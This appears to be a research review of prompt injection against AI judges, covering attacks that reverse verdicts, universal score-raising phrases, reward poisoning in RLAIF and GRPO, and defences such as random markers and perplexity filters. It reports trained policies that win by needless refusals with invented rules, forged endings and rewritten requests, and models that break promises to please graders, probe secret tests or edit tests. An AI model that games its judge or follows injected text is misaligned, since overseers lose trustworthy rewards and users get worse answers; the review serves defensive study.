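The thesis describes a stronger attack than a fixed note, a search that changes individual tokens, paraphrases whole passages, and keeps the versions that work best. The search needs no access to the judge's weights. It succeeded 73.8 percent of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Text found on one open model also worked on another up to 62.6 percent of the time. Running this search on Opus 5.5 or GPT-5.6 would do much to show whether the newer judges are harder to fool or have just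 faced easier tests.

### What size, reasoning and training explain

Small judges fail more often on average, and Subramanian concludes that the weakness is mainly limited to them. Results from the decision models only partly support this. The table shows how often the note reversed correct verdicts from several decision models that come in more than one size.

| Family | Reversal rate by size (billions of parameters) |
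|---|---|
| pplx (Perplexity) | 4.5: 16.7%; 27: 4.7% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 9: 40.4%; 27: 17.7% |
| DReX | 9: 17.7%; 27: 0.0%; 35: 27.8% |
| Kev | 0.8: 23%; 4: 32%; 9: 36% |

Size alone is a poor guide to whether a judge is safe. The larger model was safer in the first two families. In the DReX family the largest model did worst, although it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The rates for Kev rise with size, but the smallest Kev model judges barely better than chance, so its 23 percent rate may be mostly noise. Across families, models with 27 billion parameters had rates from 0 to 17.7 percent.

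Reasoning explains even less of the resistance to these texts. GPT-5.6 went from 2.3 to 1.1 percent when it reasoned before answering, a difference of about three verdicts. Haiku ran without reasoning, and DReX-Max doesn't write anything, yet both resisted the note. Reasoning could still help a weak judge. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench from 65.6 to 84.0 percent, but Subramanian didn't test the reasoning version with injected text. That would have been the most informative comparison, because the version without reasoning had so much room to improve.

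Training seems to matter more. Kev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B start from the same base model with 4 billion parameters. Kev's developer trained it to choose among fixed options, and Qwen's developer trained its model to follow instructions in conversation. The note reversed 32.2 percent of Kev's correct verdicts and 77.3 percent of Qwen's. The forged system message reversed 8.8 percent of Kev's and 42.8 percent of Qwen's.

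The forged message used the same markers that Qwen's chat format uses to start and end a message, which may explain part of that second gap. The two models also give their verdicts in different ways, so training isn't the only difference between them. JudgeLM-13B, an open model trained specifically to judge, was among the more robust models that Li, Xu and colleagues tested, which is some further evidence that such training helps.

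Outsiders can only infer what training contributes to the closed judges' resistance. *Important You should give me full credits!* attributes this resistance to dedicated protection against prompt injection, but the developers don't publish enough detail to confirm that explanation.

Haiku's results fit that explanation. It was about 14 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 without reasoning on both benchmarks, but the note reversed the same share of its correct verdicts. Resistance to injected text therefore seems partly separate from skill at judging, and a developer could improve one without the other.

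## Is comparing answers in one prompt riskier than scoring each alone?

Most of the attack success rates for 2026 judges come from comparisons, so they don't show whether comparing answers made the judges easier to fool. The main argument for scoring each answer alone is that an attacker can't change anyone else's score.

Separate scoring also makes it easier to recover from an injection. If an operator ranks eight answers by their separate scores and later finds injected text in one, the operator can delete that answer and the other seven keep their order. If the judge compared all eight in one prompt, the injected text may have changed the order of the other seven too, so the operator has to run the comparison again without it.

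Scoring each answer alone doesn't help much if it makes scores easier to inflate. An attacker who can get the top score by adding four words to their own answer doesn't need to lower a rival's score.

### Four words that raise almost any score

Raina et al. looked for short phrases that would raise a judge's assessment of any text they were added to. They used SummEval, which has 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, and TopicalChat, which has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. The judge either scored each text from 1 to 5 or compared every pair in both orders.

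To find a phrase, Raina et al. tried every word in an English word list, kept the one that helped most on average, and repeated this until the phrase had four words. The judge was FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They searched on a fifth of the passages and tested on the rest, with a separate phrase for each format and each quality being judged.

The measure of success was the average rank of the text containing the phrase when judged against unaltered texts. An average rank of 1 means the text always came first.

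| Quality judged | Rank without the phrase | With phrase, separate scoring | With phrase, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall | 8.5 of 16 | 1.03 | 7.96 |
| SummEval, consistency | 8.5 of 16 | 1.71 | 6.32 |
| TopicalChat, overall | 3.5 of 6 | 1.07 | 3.16 |

In the first row, the phrase raised the average score from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. In comparisons, the phrase for the same task raised the average probability of winning only from 50 to 51.3 percent.

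Raina et al. then tried the scoring phrases on three judges they hadn't used in the search, and the phrases didn't always work. For overall quality on TopicalChat, the phrase moved the average rank to 1.09 on Llama-2-7B, but only to 2.98 on Mistral-7B. On GPT-3.5 the rank got slightly worse, at 3.79, although the first three words alone had improved it to 2.28. Raina et al. suggest that longer phrases may fit FlanT5-xl too closely. On SummEval, the phrase for overall quality helped on Llama-2-7B but had the opposite effect on the other two.

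Ranks can exaggerate how much a judge's scores have changed. Llama-2-7B gave the TopicalChat replies average scores between 2.27 and 2.46, depending on which system had written them. One added word raised the overall average by only 0.3 points, from 2.32 to 2.62, but improved the average rank from 3.5 to 1.57. When scores without an attack are this close together, a small increase is enough to make an operator who picks the highest-scoring answer choose the attacker's.

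### Why a rival in view might help

A judge that scores one answer alone has no other answer to compare it with when choosing between a 4 and a 5, so a few injected words of praise may be enough to raise the score. When the prompt also contains a rival answer, the judge can compare the two, and the injected phrase has to make the attacker's answer look better than the rival. A universal phrase has to do this against any rival.

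Raina et al. also tested whether the resistance came from running each comparison in both orders, which meant the phrase had to make the label "A" more likely when the attacker's text came first and less likely when it came second. They repeated the search with the attacker's text always in the same position. The best phrases still reached average ranks of only about 6 and 7 out of 16, so the conflict between the two orders can't explain most of the resistance.

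The choice of judge may explain some of it. FlanT5-xl is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part processes the whole prompt in both directions before another part writes the reply. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* tested hand-written commands on models including FlanT5-xl and found that encoder-decoder models strongly resisted them when comparing passages. Most current judges are decoder-only models, which process text from left to right. Raina et al. transferred the comparison phrases to two decoder-only models with little effect, but those phrases had barely worked on FlanT5-xl to begin with.

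Comparisons by decoder-only judges can fail. JudgeDeceiver won about 90 percent of them, using 20 tokens that had to work for only one question. The search method alone doesn't explain the difference, because a similar gradient search improved the SummEval comparison phrase on FlanT5-xl only from an average rank of 7.96 to 7.88. Raina et al.'s results are therefore good evidence that scoring is easier to attack with a short, universal phrase, but they don't show that comparison is safe from an attacker who prepares text for a particular question and judge.

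### Three formats and newer judges

Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested seven more recent judges on three tasks:

- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the judge decided whether an answer was correct. The prompt included the right answer.
- On MT-Bench, the judge scored an answer from 1 to 10. Any score of 5 or more counted as a success for the attacker.
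- On Arena-Hard-Auto v2, the judge compared two answers. The attacker had to win outright against an answer from OpenAI's o3-mini, without knowing which position the attacker's text would occupy.

As with the null model, each attack was a single text used as the whole answer to every question. A language model wrote an attack, received the attack's success rate on 20 questions and some of the judge's replies, and revised it over seven turns. Gros and Gleave ran 18 of these searches for each combination of judge, task and prompt layout, then tested the best attack from each search on 60 new questions. The table gives average success rates when the instructions and answers were in one ordinary user message.

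| Judge | Correct or incorrect | 1 to 10, first score counts | 1 to 10, last score counts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 21% | 4% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 81% | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | excluded | excluded | 2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 56% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 50% | 67% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 51% | 33% | 10% |

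The two middle columns differ because of the parser. The standard MT-Bench software takes the first score in brackets in the judge's reply. If the judge quotes a 10 from the injected text and then ends with a score of 1, the software records a 10. Gros and Gleave repeated the searches with a parser that takes the last score instead, and the success rate on Sonnet fell from 81 to 1 percent. They excluded Haiku's scores because Haiku often wrote them in a form that the standard parser couldn't read.

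With the last score counted, the average rate for the remaining six judges was 8 percent for separate scoring and 6 percent for comparisons. Much of the apparent weakness of separate scoring therefore came from a flaw in ordinary software that an operator can fix.

The formats also can't be compared directly because their success thresholds differ in difficulty. These six judges gave real answers from GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, average scores between 8.1 and 9.4, so injected text that scored 5 would count as a success but would almost never be the highest-scoring answer in a list. The comparison test was much stricter, since even real answers from GPT-4.1-nano, an older small model, had win rates of only 13 to 29 percent against o3-mini's answers. A fairer test would use the same questions and rival answers in every format and count only the cases in which the attacker's text ranked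 first.

The low attack success rates for comparisons also depended on hiding the attacker's position. Text that always demands "A" can win at most half the time if its position is random. When Gros and Gleave always put the attacker's text second and told the attacker so, the success rate rose from 9 to about 40 percent on GPT-5.4-mini, but only from 0 to about 2 percent on GPT-5.4. Random order protects some judges from simple commands, though the null model's forged comparison worked from both positions.

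The results for correct-or-incorrect verdicts are harder to dismiss, because an attack succeeded when the judge passed text containing no solution, even though the right answer was in the prompt. The attacks typically repeated the desired verdict and claimed that the answer had already passed a check. GPT-5.4-mini accepted the same texts 71 percent of the time without reasoning first and 25 percent of the time when it did, but the test didn't include a search for new attacks against the reasoning version.

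Gros and Gleave tested whether putting the untrusted answer in a tool message, the least trusted type, would protect the judge. Attacks succeeded clearly more often with the tool message in 29 of 60 comparisons between layouts, and clearly less often in only one. The effect was strongest for correct-or-incorrect verdicts. Tool results are usually reliable in training, so models may have learned to believe tool messages, including a false claim that an answer has passed a check.

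### The same injected text in two formats

A better comparison of formats uses the same questions, judges and injected text for each. Subramanian did this with the 14 decision models. Each model compared pairs of answers and also assessed the answers in separate requests, using a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Six were general, such as whether the answer was correct and complete, and Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote three to six more for each prompt. The answer with the better average result won.

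The table shows how often injected text reversed a correct verdict from six of these models.

| Decision model | Note, comparison | Note, checklist | Forged system message, comparison | Forged system message, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury-Decide | 49.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% | 7.7% |
| DReX v2.0 | 27.8% | 22.2% | 4.1% | 17.5% |
| Jev 1.14 | 23.3% | 4.9% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Span-02 | 20.2% | 23.0% | 7.7% | 19.7% |
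| pplx-decider 1.2 | 4.7% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DReX-Max | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 21.7% |

The note often swayed nine models in comparisons, and all of them except Span-02 were less vulnerable to it with checklists. But with checklists, the forged system message was much more effective against some models, including DReX-Max, which had been one of the safest. An operator who tested only the note would wrongly conclude that checklists were a general improvement.

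The wording of the two texts may explain part of this. The note's claim that its answer deserves to be rated the better one makes little sense when the judge sees only one answer. The forged system message includes demands for both first place and the maximum score, so it suits either format. A note written for separate scoring might have worked better against the checklists.

Dividing the judgment into many questions may also matter more than separating the answers. When Kev-4B gave each answer a single overall score, the note reversed 33.0 percent of its correct verdicts, about the same as the 32.2 percent in comparisons. With the checklist, the rate fell to 24.2 percent. A plain statement that the writer had double-checked the answer reversed 25.3 percent of verdicts with the single score, but 9.8 percent in comparisons.

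In the Kev family, the safer format depended on model size. From the smallest version to the largest, the injected note's success rate rose from 23 to 36 percent in comparisons but fell from 42 to 16 percent with checklists. The smallest version is a weak judge, but both trends also hold between the versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

### Style changes favour separate scoring

An attacker can also try to win without addressing the judge. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite the losing answers in MT-Bench pairs to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Across four open judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rewritten answer became the winner about 35 percent of the time when the judges compared both answers in one prompt, and about 9 percent of the time when they scored each answer separately.

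Part of that stability may come from scores that barely distinguish between answers. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used pairs of answers that differed only in style and followed their formatting instructions equally well, so a tie was the right result. The separate scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases, compared with only 2 to 7 percent for the comparisons. But a judge that gives nearly every answer the same score will also miss small differences that matter.

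Raina et al., by contrast, found that scoring each answer alone was riskier with their attack phrases, so the safer format may depend on the attack. A judge comparing answers has to choose one, so a confident tone can tip the choice when the answers are close in quality. A judge scoring each answer alone ignores small differences in style but may be more easily swayed by words it associates with a high score.

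### How many outsiders share a prompt

The formats differ more clearly in what an attacker can forge and whom a successful attack can harm. An attacker can replace or discredit a rival's answer, or decide which of two other people wins, only when the judge compares answers in one prompt. Those other people cannot prevent this, however good their answers are.

This extra harm requires text from at least two outsiders in the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, a submission shares its prompt only with the baseline answer, which the benchmark supplies. A cheating developer can raise their own win rate but can't change the verdicts on anyone else's submission. Comparing each submission with a fixed, trusted answer therefore gives rival developers the main advantage of separate scoring. Search results and tool descriptions lack this protection if the operator puts them all in one list.

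### When comparison is worth the risk

Comparing answers is often more accurate than scoring each alone, but not always. Raina et al. measured how well each judge's ranking of overall quality matched human ratings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On SummEval, FlanT5-xl reached 0.55 by comparing and 0.25 by scoring. On TopicalChat, Mistral-7B reached 0.39 by comparing and 0.52 by scoring. GPT-3.5, a much larger model, reached 0.53 on SummEval and 0.56 on TopicalChat by scoring. Comparing every pair of a passage's 16 summaries in both orders takes 15 times as many calls as scoring each summary, so an operator may do better to spend the money on a stronger judge.

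Checklists mainly helped the weaker decision models. They raised four models' accuracy on LLMBar by 8 to 17 percentage points. For the five strongest models, checklists were significantly better than comparison in only one case, pplx-decider on the RM-Bench benchmark. An operator with a strong judge and two answers of similar quality gains little accuracy from a checklist, which also needs another model to write its questions.

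Scoring each answer alone can be very accurate if the scale is fine enough. Subramanian had Claude Opus 5.5 score 16 answers to each question and pick the highest. On a scale from 1 to 6, an average of 10 answers shared the top score, and the winner was correct 67 percent of the time, with ties split evenly. On a scale from 1 to 100, about two answers tied, and accuracy rose to 91 percent.

However, the finer scale probably gives an attacker more to gain. If ten honest answers already have a 6 out of 6 and software breaks ties at random, an attacker who forces another 6 wins about one time in eleven. On a 100-point scale, a forced 100 would often win outright.

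If a question has one checkable answer, the operator can have a strong model solve it once, then use a cheap judge to check whether each candidate matches that answer. With this method, Jev picked a correct answer from 16 candidates 91 percent of the time, as often as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, at about a sixteenth of the cost. Subramanian didn't test this method with injected text, and the GSM8K results show that a judge given the right answer can still accept a false claim.

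Comparison is still better when no such answer exists, the candidates are close in quality, and few of the answers in the prompt come from outsiders. When many outsiders submit answers, an operator could score each answer separately and then compare only the top two, in both orders. For 16 answers, this takes 18 calls, while comparing all pairs in both orders takes 240. An attacker would have to succeed in both formats to win, but one who reached the top two could still discredit the other answer.

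## What happens when the judge's verdict is the reward in training?

When a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, the model can learn to write text that sways the judge, even if no one planned an attack. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever the judge preferred, whether or not that preference was justified. The effects also last longer than in a search engine, where a swayed verdict spoils one result. In training, it changes the model, including its answers to questions the judge never saw.

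### Preference labels

When a judge's verdicts serve as preference labels, as in RLAIF, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict them. The usual formula for its prediction is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b))))

where R(a) is the score the reward model gives to answer *a*, which later serves as the policy's reward.

JudgeDeceiver includes a case study of attacks on preference labelling. An attacker who gets the judge to choose a worse answer puts a false label in the data, and a false label can change the reward model more than a true one. Suppose the reward model scores *a*, the better answer, 2 points above *b*, which means it gives *a* an 88 percent chance of winning. Each label shifts this difference in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite verdict. A true label therefore has a weight of 0.12 and a false one 0.88, about seven times as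 much.

Random errors still do limited damage because most labels are right. If 5 percent of the labels on such pairs are wrong, the best-fitting difference in scores is log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, so *a* keeps a much higher score.

Poisoned labels do more harm than random errors because the answers that falsely won all contain the injected text. The reward model can fit both the poisoned labels and the rest by treating that text as a sign of a good answer. A developer who checks a random sample of labels might find only a few errors, no more than a judge that read no injected text would make.

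Stored labels at least give the developer time to search the answers for injected text before training starts. An attack success rate against the judge doesn't measure how many poisoned labels it takes to change the finished model's behaviour.

### A group of four answers

A developer can also use the verdicts directly as rewards. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the judge compares each with every other. An answer's reward is its win rate within the group:

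rᵢ = (number of other answers that answer i beats) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, then converts each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the policy writes four answers, A (the best) to D (the worst), and the judge ranks them correctly. Suppose instead that D contains injected text that makes the judge prefer D to each of the others, while the judge still puts A, B and C in the right order relative to one another.

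| Answer | Reward without injection | Advantage | Reward with injected text in D | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.34 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| B | 2/3 | 0.45 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| C | 1/3 | −0.45 | 0 | −1.34 |
| D | 0 | −1.34 | 1 | 1.34 |

In both cases the average reward is ½ and the population standard deviation is 0.37. The best honest answer, A, keeps only a third of its advantage. B's advantage goes from positive to negative, so training now discourages B instead of encouraging it, even though B's text is the same and the judge still prefers it to C.

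Scoring each answer separately doesn't prevent this. Injected text can't change another answer's score, but it can change that answer's advantage, because GRPO measures every score against the rest of the group. Suppose the judge gives answers A, B, C and D scores of 8, 6, 5 and 3 out of 9, and injected text raises D's score to 9. The group's average rises from 5.5 to 7, A's advantage falls from 1.39 to 0.63, and B's falls from 0.28 to −0.63.

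### How injected text spreads without an attacker

A policy samples its answers partly at random, so an answer will occasionally end with praise for itself or a line that looks like the end of a document. If that answer wins, GRPO gives all of its tokens the same positive advantage, including those unrelated to the question. Even if only one sample in 1,000 contains such text, eight samples for each of 1,000 questions will produce about eight answers that training could reinforce.

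The next table assumes groups of four and a judge that always prefers an answer with injected text to one without.

| Answers with injected text | Their average advantage | Average advantage of the honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1.34 | −0.45 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.45 | −1.34 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | none left |

Once three of the four answers contain injected text, the remaining answer gets the lowest possible advantage, however good it is. When all four contain it, the judge still has to rank them and the top-ranked answer gets an advantage of 1.34, so training favours whichever version of the injected text sways the judge most.

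A fixed scale could stop this escalation, because once every answer gets the top score, none is rewarded over the others. But developers sometimes use the judge's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. Two answers might then get 8.97 and 8.98, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even that difference into a full-sized advantage.

### Training on judges with and without reasoning

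*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a March 2026 study by researchers at Meta and Yale, shows this happening in an experiment. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as a reference judge that scored answers from 0 to 9, and they treated its scores as correct. They then trained smaller judges, based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, on about 164,000 of these scored answers.

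Some of the small judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion, reasoned first, which they had learned by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps with eight answers per question. The reference judge gave no rewards during this stage and only scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate test questions.

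Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from those judges. The reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger training judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Penalizing the policy for drifting too far from the original model didn't help at any of the four strengths tried, and neither did giving the training judge a marking guide for each question, written by the reference judge.

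With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the rising scores did not mean the training had succeeded.

One test question asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The Llama policy produced a refusal citing platform rules, followed by a line marking the end of the response, praise for the refusal, and a list of invented rules that banned exactly this kind of essay. The reference judge treated the invented rules as real in its reasoning, found nothing adversarial, and gave the answer 9 out of 9. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 answers they inspected.

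Standard accuracy tests did not predict the difference between the two kinds of judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. Yet training with the slightly higher-scoring judge produced the policies that the reference judge came to rate lower. The tests use ordinary answers, whereas a policy finds unusual ones over hundreds of training steps.

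The reasoning judges' apparent success seems to have come from imitating the reference judge. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without the reference judge's written reasoning, its scores for the resulting policies fell, as they had with the non-reasoning judges. Imitating longer reasoning also helped. The scores fell further with judges that wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning than with judges that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 did best.

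The small judges probably copied the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so text that fooled one also fooled the other. If so, copying the reference judge more closely mainly made the attack transfer better.

### Results on Arena-Hard-V2

The researchers also trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy on comparisons, using the win-rate reward described above and an 8-billion-parameter judge. They tried only this policy because comparing answers took about six times as long as scoring them. Similarly, the reference judge kept favouring the policy's answers when the training judge reasoned, but stopped favouring them when the training judge didn't.

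They then used Arena-Hard-V2, the second version of Arena-Hard-Auto, to test the two Llama policies trained with reasoning judges. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, compared the policies' answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 250 creative writing tasks and those of o3-mini on 500 hard prompts. The win rates include the benchmark's correction for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
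|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on separate scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

A small model from 2024 had almost matched o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2025. Without the style correction, the policy trained on comparisons did even better, winning 99.2 percent of the creative writing comparisons and 97.2 percent of the others. The published results don't include the original Llama-3.1-8B, so they don't show exactly how much training improved its scores. But Nemotron, a related model with nearly nine times as many parameters, scored far lower.

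The policy trained on separate scores did much worse on the hard prompts. For those prompts, the judge first writes its own answer, which may make a needless refusal stand out. The creative writing template lacks this step. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the step didn't stop the policy trained on comparisons.

### How invented requirements count against a rival

The policy trained on comparisons used forged endings and repetitive self-praise, but it usually did not need to refuse. Its most effective trick seems to have been rewriting the user's request. In one example, a user asked for a Python script that takes screenshots from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a script, then restated the request with added demands for two particular headings, an exact list of software and a fixed last word. It then gave an answer that met all the added demands.

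GPT-4.1 listed the extra demands as if the user had made them. It marked down o3-mini's detailed script, which looked like it would work, for not meeting them, and gave the strongest possible verdict in the policy's favor. The policy's script calls a function that its video library doesn't seem to have, so it probably wouldn't run.

Text injected into an answer can add criteria for the judge to apply. When the judge compares answers in one prompt, the attacker's answer meets the new criteria, and a rival answer written without knowledge of them fails. When the judge scores each answer separately, the added criteria can only help the attacker's answer and can't lower a rival's score.

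The template requires the judge to write its own answer as an independent standard, but this gave no protection in this example. GPT-4.1, the judge, wrote an answer that followed the invented demands and closely matched the policy's text. The template also puts all its instructions before the candidates' answers, and the policy's answer came second, so its forged request was among the last things the judge read.

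### Why warnings in the judge prompt failed

The judges used to train these policies already had warnings in their prompts. Markers showed where each answer began and ended, and the judges were instructed to treat everything between them as part of the answer. The prompts also included an instruction to treat any answer crafted to get a high score as very poor. But the policies trained against these prompts from the start, so training rewarded text that got past the warnings.

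The Meta and Yale researchers then tried to make gpt-oss-120b recognise the strategy of refusing and inventing rules. They changed the prompt's format, wording and structure, warned the judge about this pattern, and added more rules to the system message. The judge still failed to detect the strategy, even though OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to resist prompt injection and follow the instruction hierarchy.

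The closed judges in Subramanian's tests did well with a similar warning, but only against fixed texts. A policy in training keeps revising its text, much like an adaptive attacker. Arena-Hard's templates contain no warning, so the policy's wins on that benchmark don't show whether a warning would have helped GPT-4.1.

The experiment has several other limits. A language model stood in for human preferences, and no people rated the answers. The two Qwen policies scored lower on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy, which the researchers attribute to differences between the base models. gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and the study doesn't include the leading judges of 2026.

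Training on a judge's scores can raise them without producing forged text. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, training could change only the preambles given to the answering model. The judge's average score rose modestly, from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10 for Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, and from 8.06 to 8.22 for Llama-3.1-70B. The strategies that training produces may depend on how much of the answer it can change.

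### Models that side with their grader

The Llama policy may have learned only phrases that win. Training could also produce a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, even against the developer's wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this habit reward-seeking, and they tested OpenAI models for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

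Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that optimises for its grader's approval behaves like one that follows its developer's wishes whenever grader and developer agree. Stating a disagreement between them in the prompt doesn't work well, since a capable model may detect the test. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while the company's leadership demands honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed.

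Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The models came from early and late in a training run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
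|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted the grader would reward. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

To check that later models weren't just more responsive to all the documents, Højmark and colleagues repeated the method with harmless coding preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested pairs of conflicting preferences, attributing each one to the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The grader's influence grew during training, on average across 14 coding tests, while the influence of the other three relative to each other changed little.

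They also tested models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. When the grader's preference switched from loops to a more compact style of Python code, an ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted its style towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, the shift was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the one trained to cheat.

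The study covers only one o3 training run, mostly short coding tasks, and a fictional code grader, not a judge that compares answers. It doesn't show that a reward-seeking model would inject text. But such a model could plausibly adapt its text to a new judge, while a model that had only learned winning phrases would need those same phrases to work on that judge.

### Reports from production training

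Reports about models that companies later released mostly concern coding, where tests and scripts do much of the grading. These reports are therefore only indirect evidence about judges that compare answers, but they show related behaviour outside a synthetic experiment.

In their review of such reports, Højmark and colleagues describe early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader might check and adjusted their output to suit it. A monitor of the model's internal activity also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. The review also describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator, in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to get information about the task's secret tests. The model's cheating rate was the highest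 METR had recorded for any public model on that test setup.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that reasoning about being graded was significant and did not always show in what the model wrote. This awareness of the grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card, about 24 percent of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6 percent showed active attempts to exploit it.

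A model that is aware of a grader won't necessarily fool it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about rewards, grading and oversight as capabilities training continued. But *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* quotes the same researchers as saying that successful cheating remained very rare across the training environments in that period.

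MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reports that learning to cheat there could lead to serious misbehaviour of other kinds. If learning to fool a judge has the same effect, a developer would have to worry about the model's other behaviour as well as the quality of its answers.

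## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Besides the warnings that failed to stop the Llama policy, an operator can change the layout of the judge prompt, screen the answers before the judge reads them, collect more than one verdict, or use a judge whose developer trained it to ignore instructions in data. Each of these defences can block some injected text with modest overhead, but none blocks all of it.

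Defences that look strong against fixed attacks often fail against an adaptive attacker, who can search for text that also evades the defence. JudgeDeceiver, for example, lowers its text's perplexity during the search to evade perplexity-based detection. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence for a defence unless the attacker had a chance to adapt the text to it.

### Changing the judge prompt

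The null model's text could imitate AlpacaEval's template because every comparison uses the same published markers. An operator can have software generate a random marker for each prompt after the answers are submitted. A marker of 16 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, has 16¹⁶ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible values, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing it. Software can also escape quotation marks in the answers by adding a character to show that they don't end the field. Both measures have almost no drawbacks, although escaping can make answers that contain code harder to read.

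A random marker lets ordinary software find the end of an answer with near certainty, but it doesn't make the judge follow that boundary. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style affects a model more than its role label does, so a judge might accept a forged ending even if its marker is wrong. No one seems to have published a test of random markers on judges that compare answers.

Repeating the request for a verdict after the answers takes just as little compute. It helps against commands that divert the judge to another task, but the null model's forged comparison relied on that final request to get a favourable verdict.

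An operator can also warn the judge to ignore claims about grading. The leading closed judges resisted Subramanian's fixed texts with such a warning in the prompt, but he did not test them without it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive language in wrong solutions to mathematics problems raised judges' scores by up to 8 percent on average, and that the effect persisted despite countermeasures in the prompt. Larger models were not much safer. Warnings also tend to cover only attacks the operator has already seen, and a policy in training can find others.

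Another defence, keeping the template secret, gave little protection in a test by Zheng and colleagues. They had ChatGPT write four reworded versions of the AlpacaEval template, searched for a prefix using only those versions, then tried the result on the official template with Llama-3-8B as the judge. The null model's length-controlled win rate was 92.1 percent, compared with 95.4 percent when the search used the official template.

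Keeping the template secret might help more with GPT-4, which was much easier to fool when the forgery copied the template's headings, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test this. However, secrecy stops outsiders from reproducing the leaderboard's results. Choosing a better template may be more useful than hiding one, since Li, Xu and colleagues found that optimising the template can make a judge more robust.

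### Filters for unnatural text

Perplexity filters can miss a short attack if they average over a whole answer, so some check one small window at a time. With windows of 32 tokens, an answer's score is

max over windows of exp(−(1/32) Σ log P(token))

Suppose an answer has 400 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 10, followed by 20 strange ones with a perplexity of 5,000. The whole answer has a perplexity of only about 13, but the last window has a perplexity of about 490.

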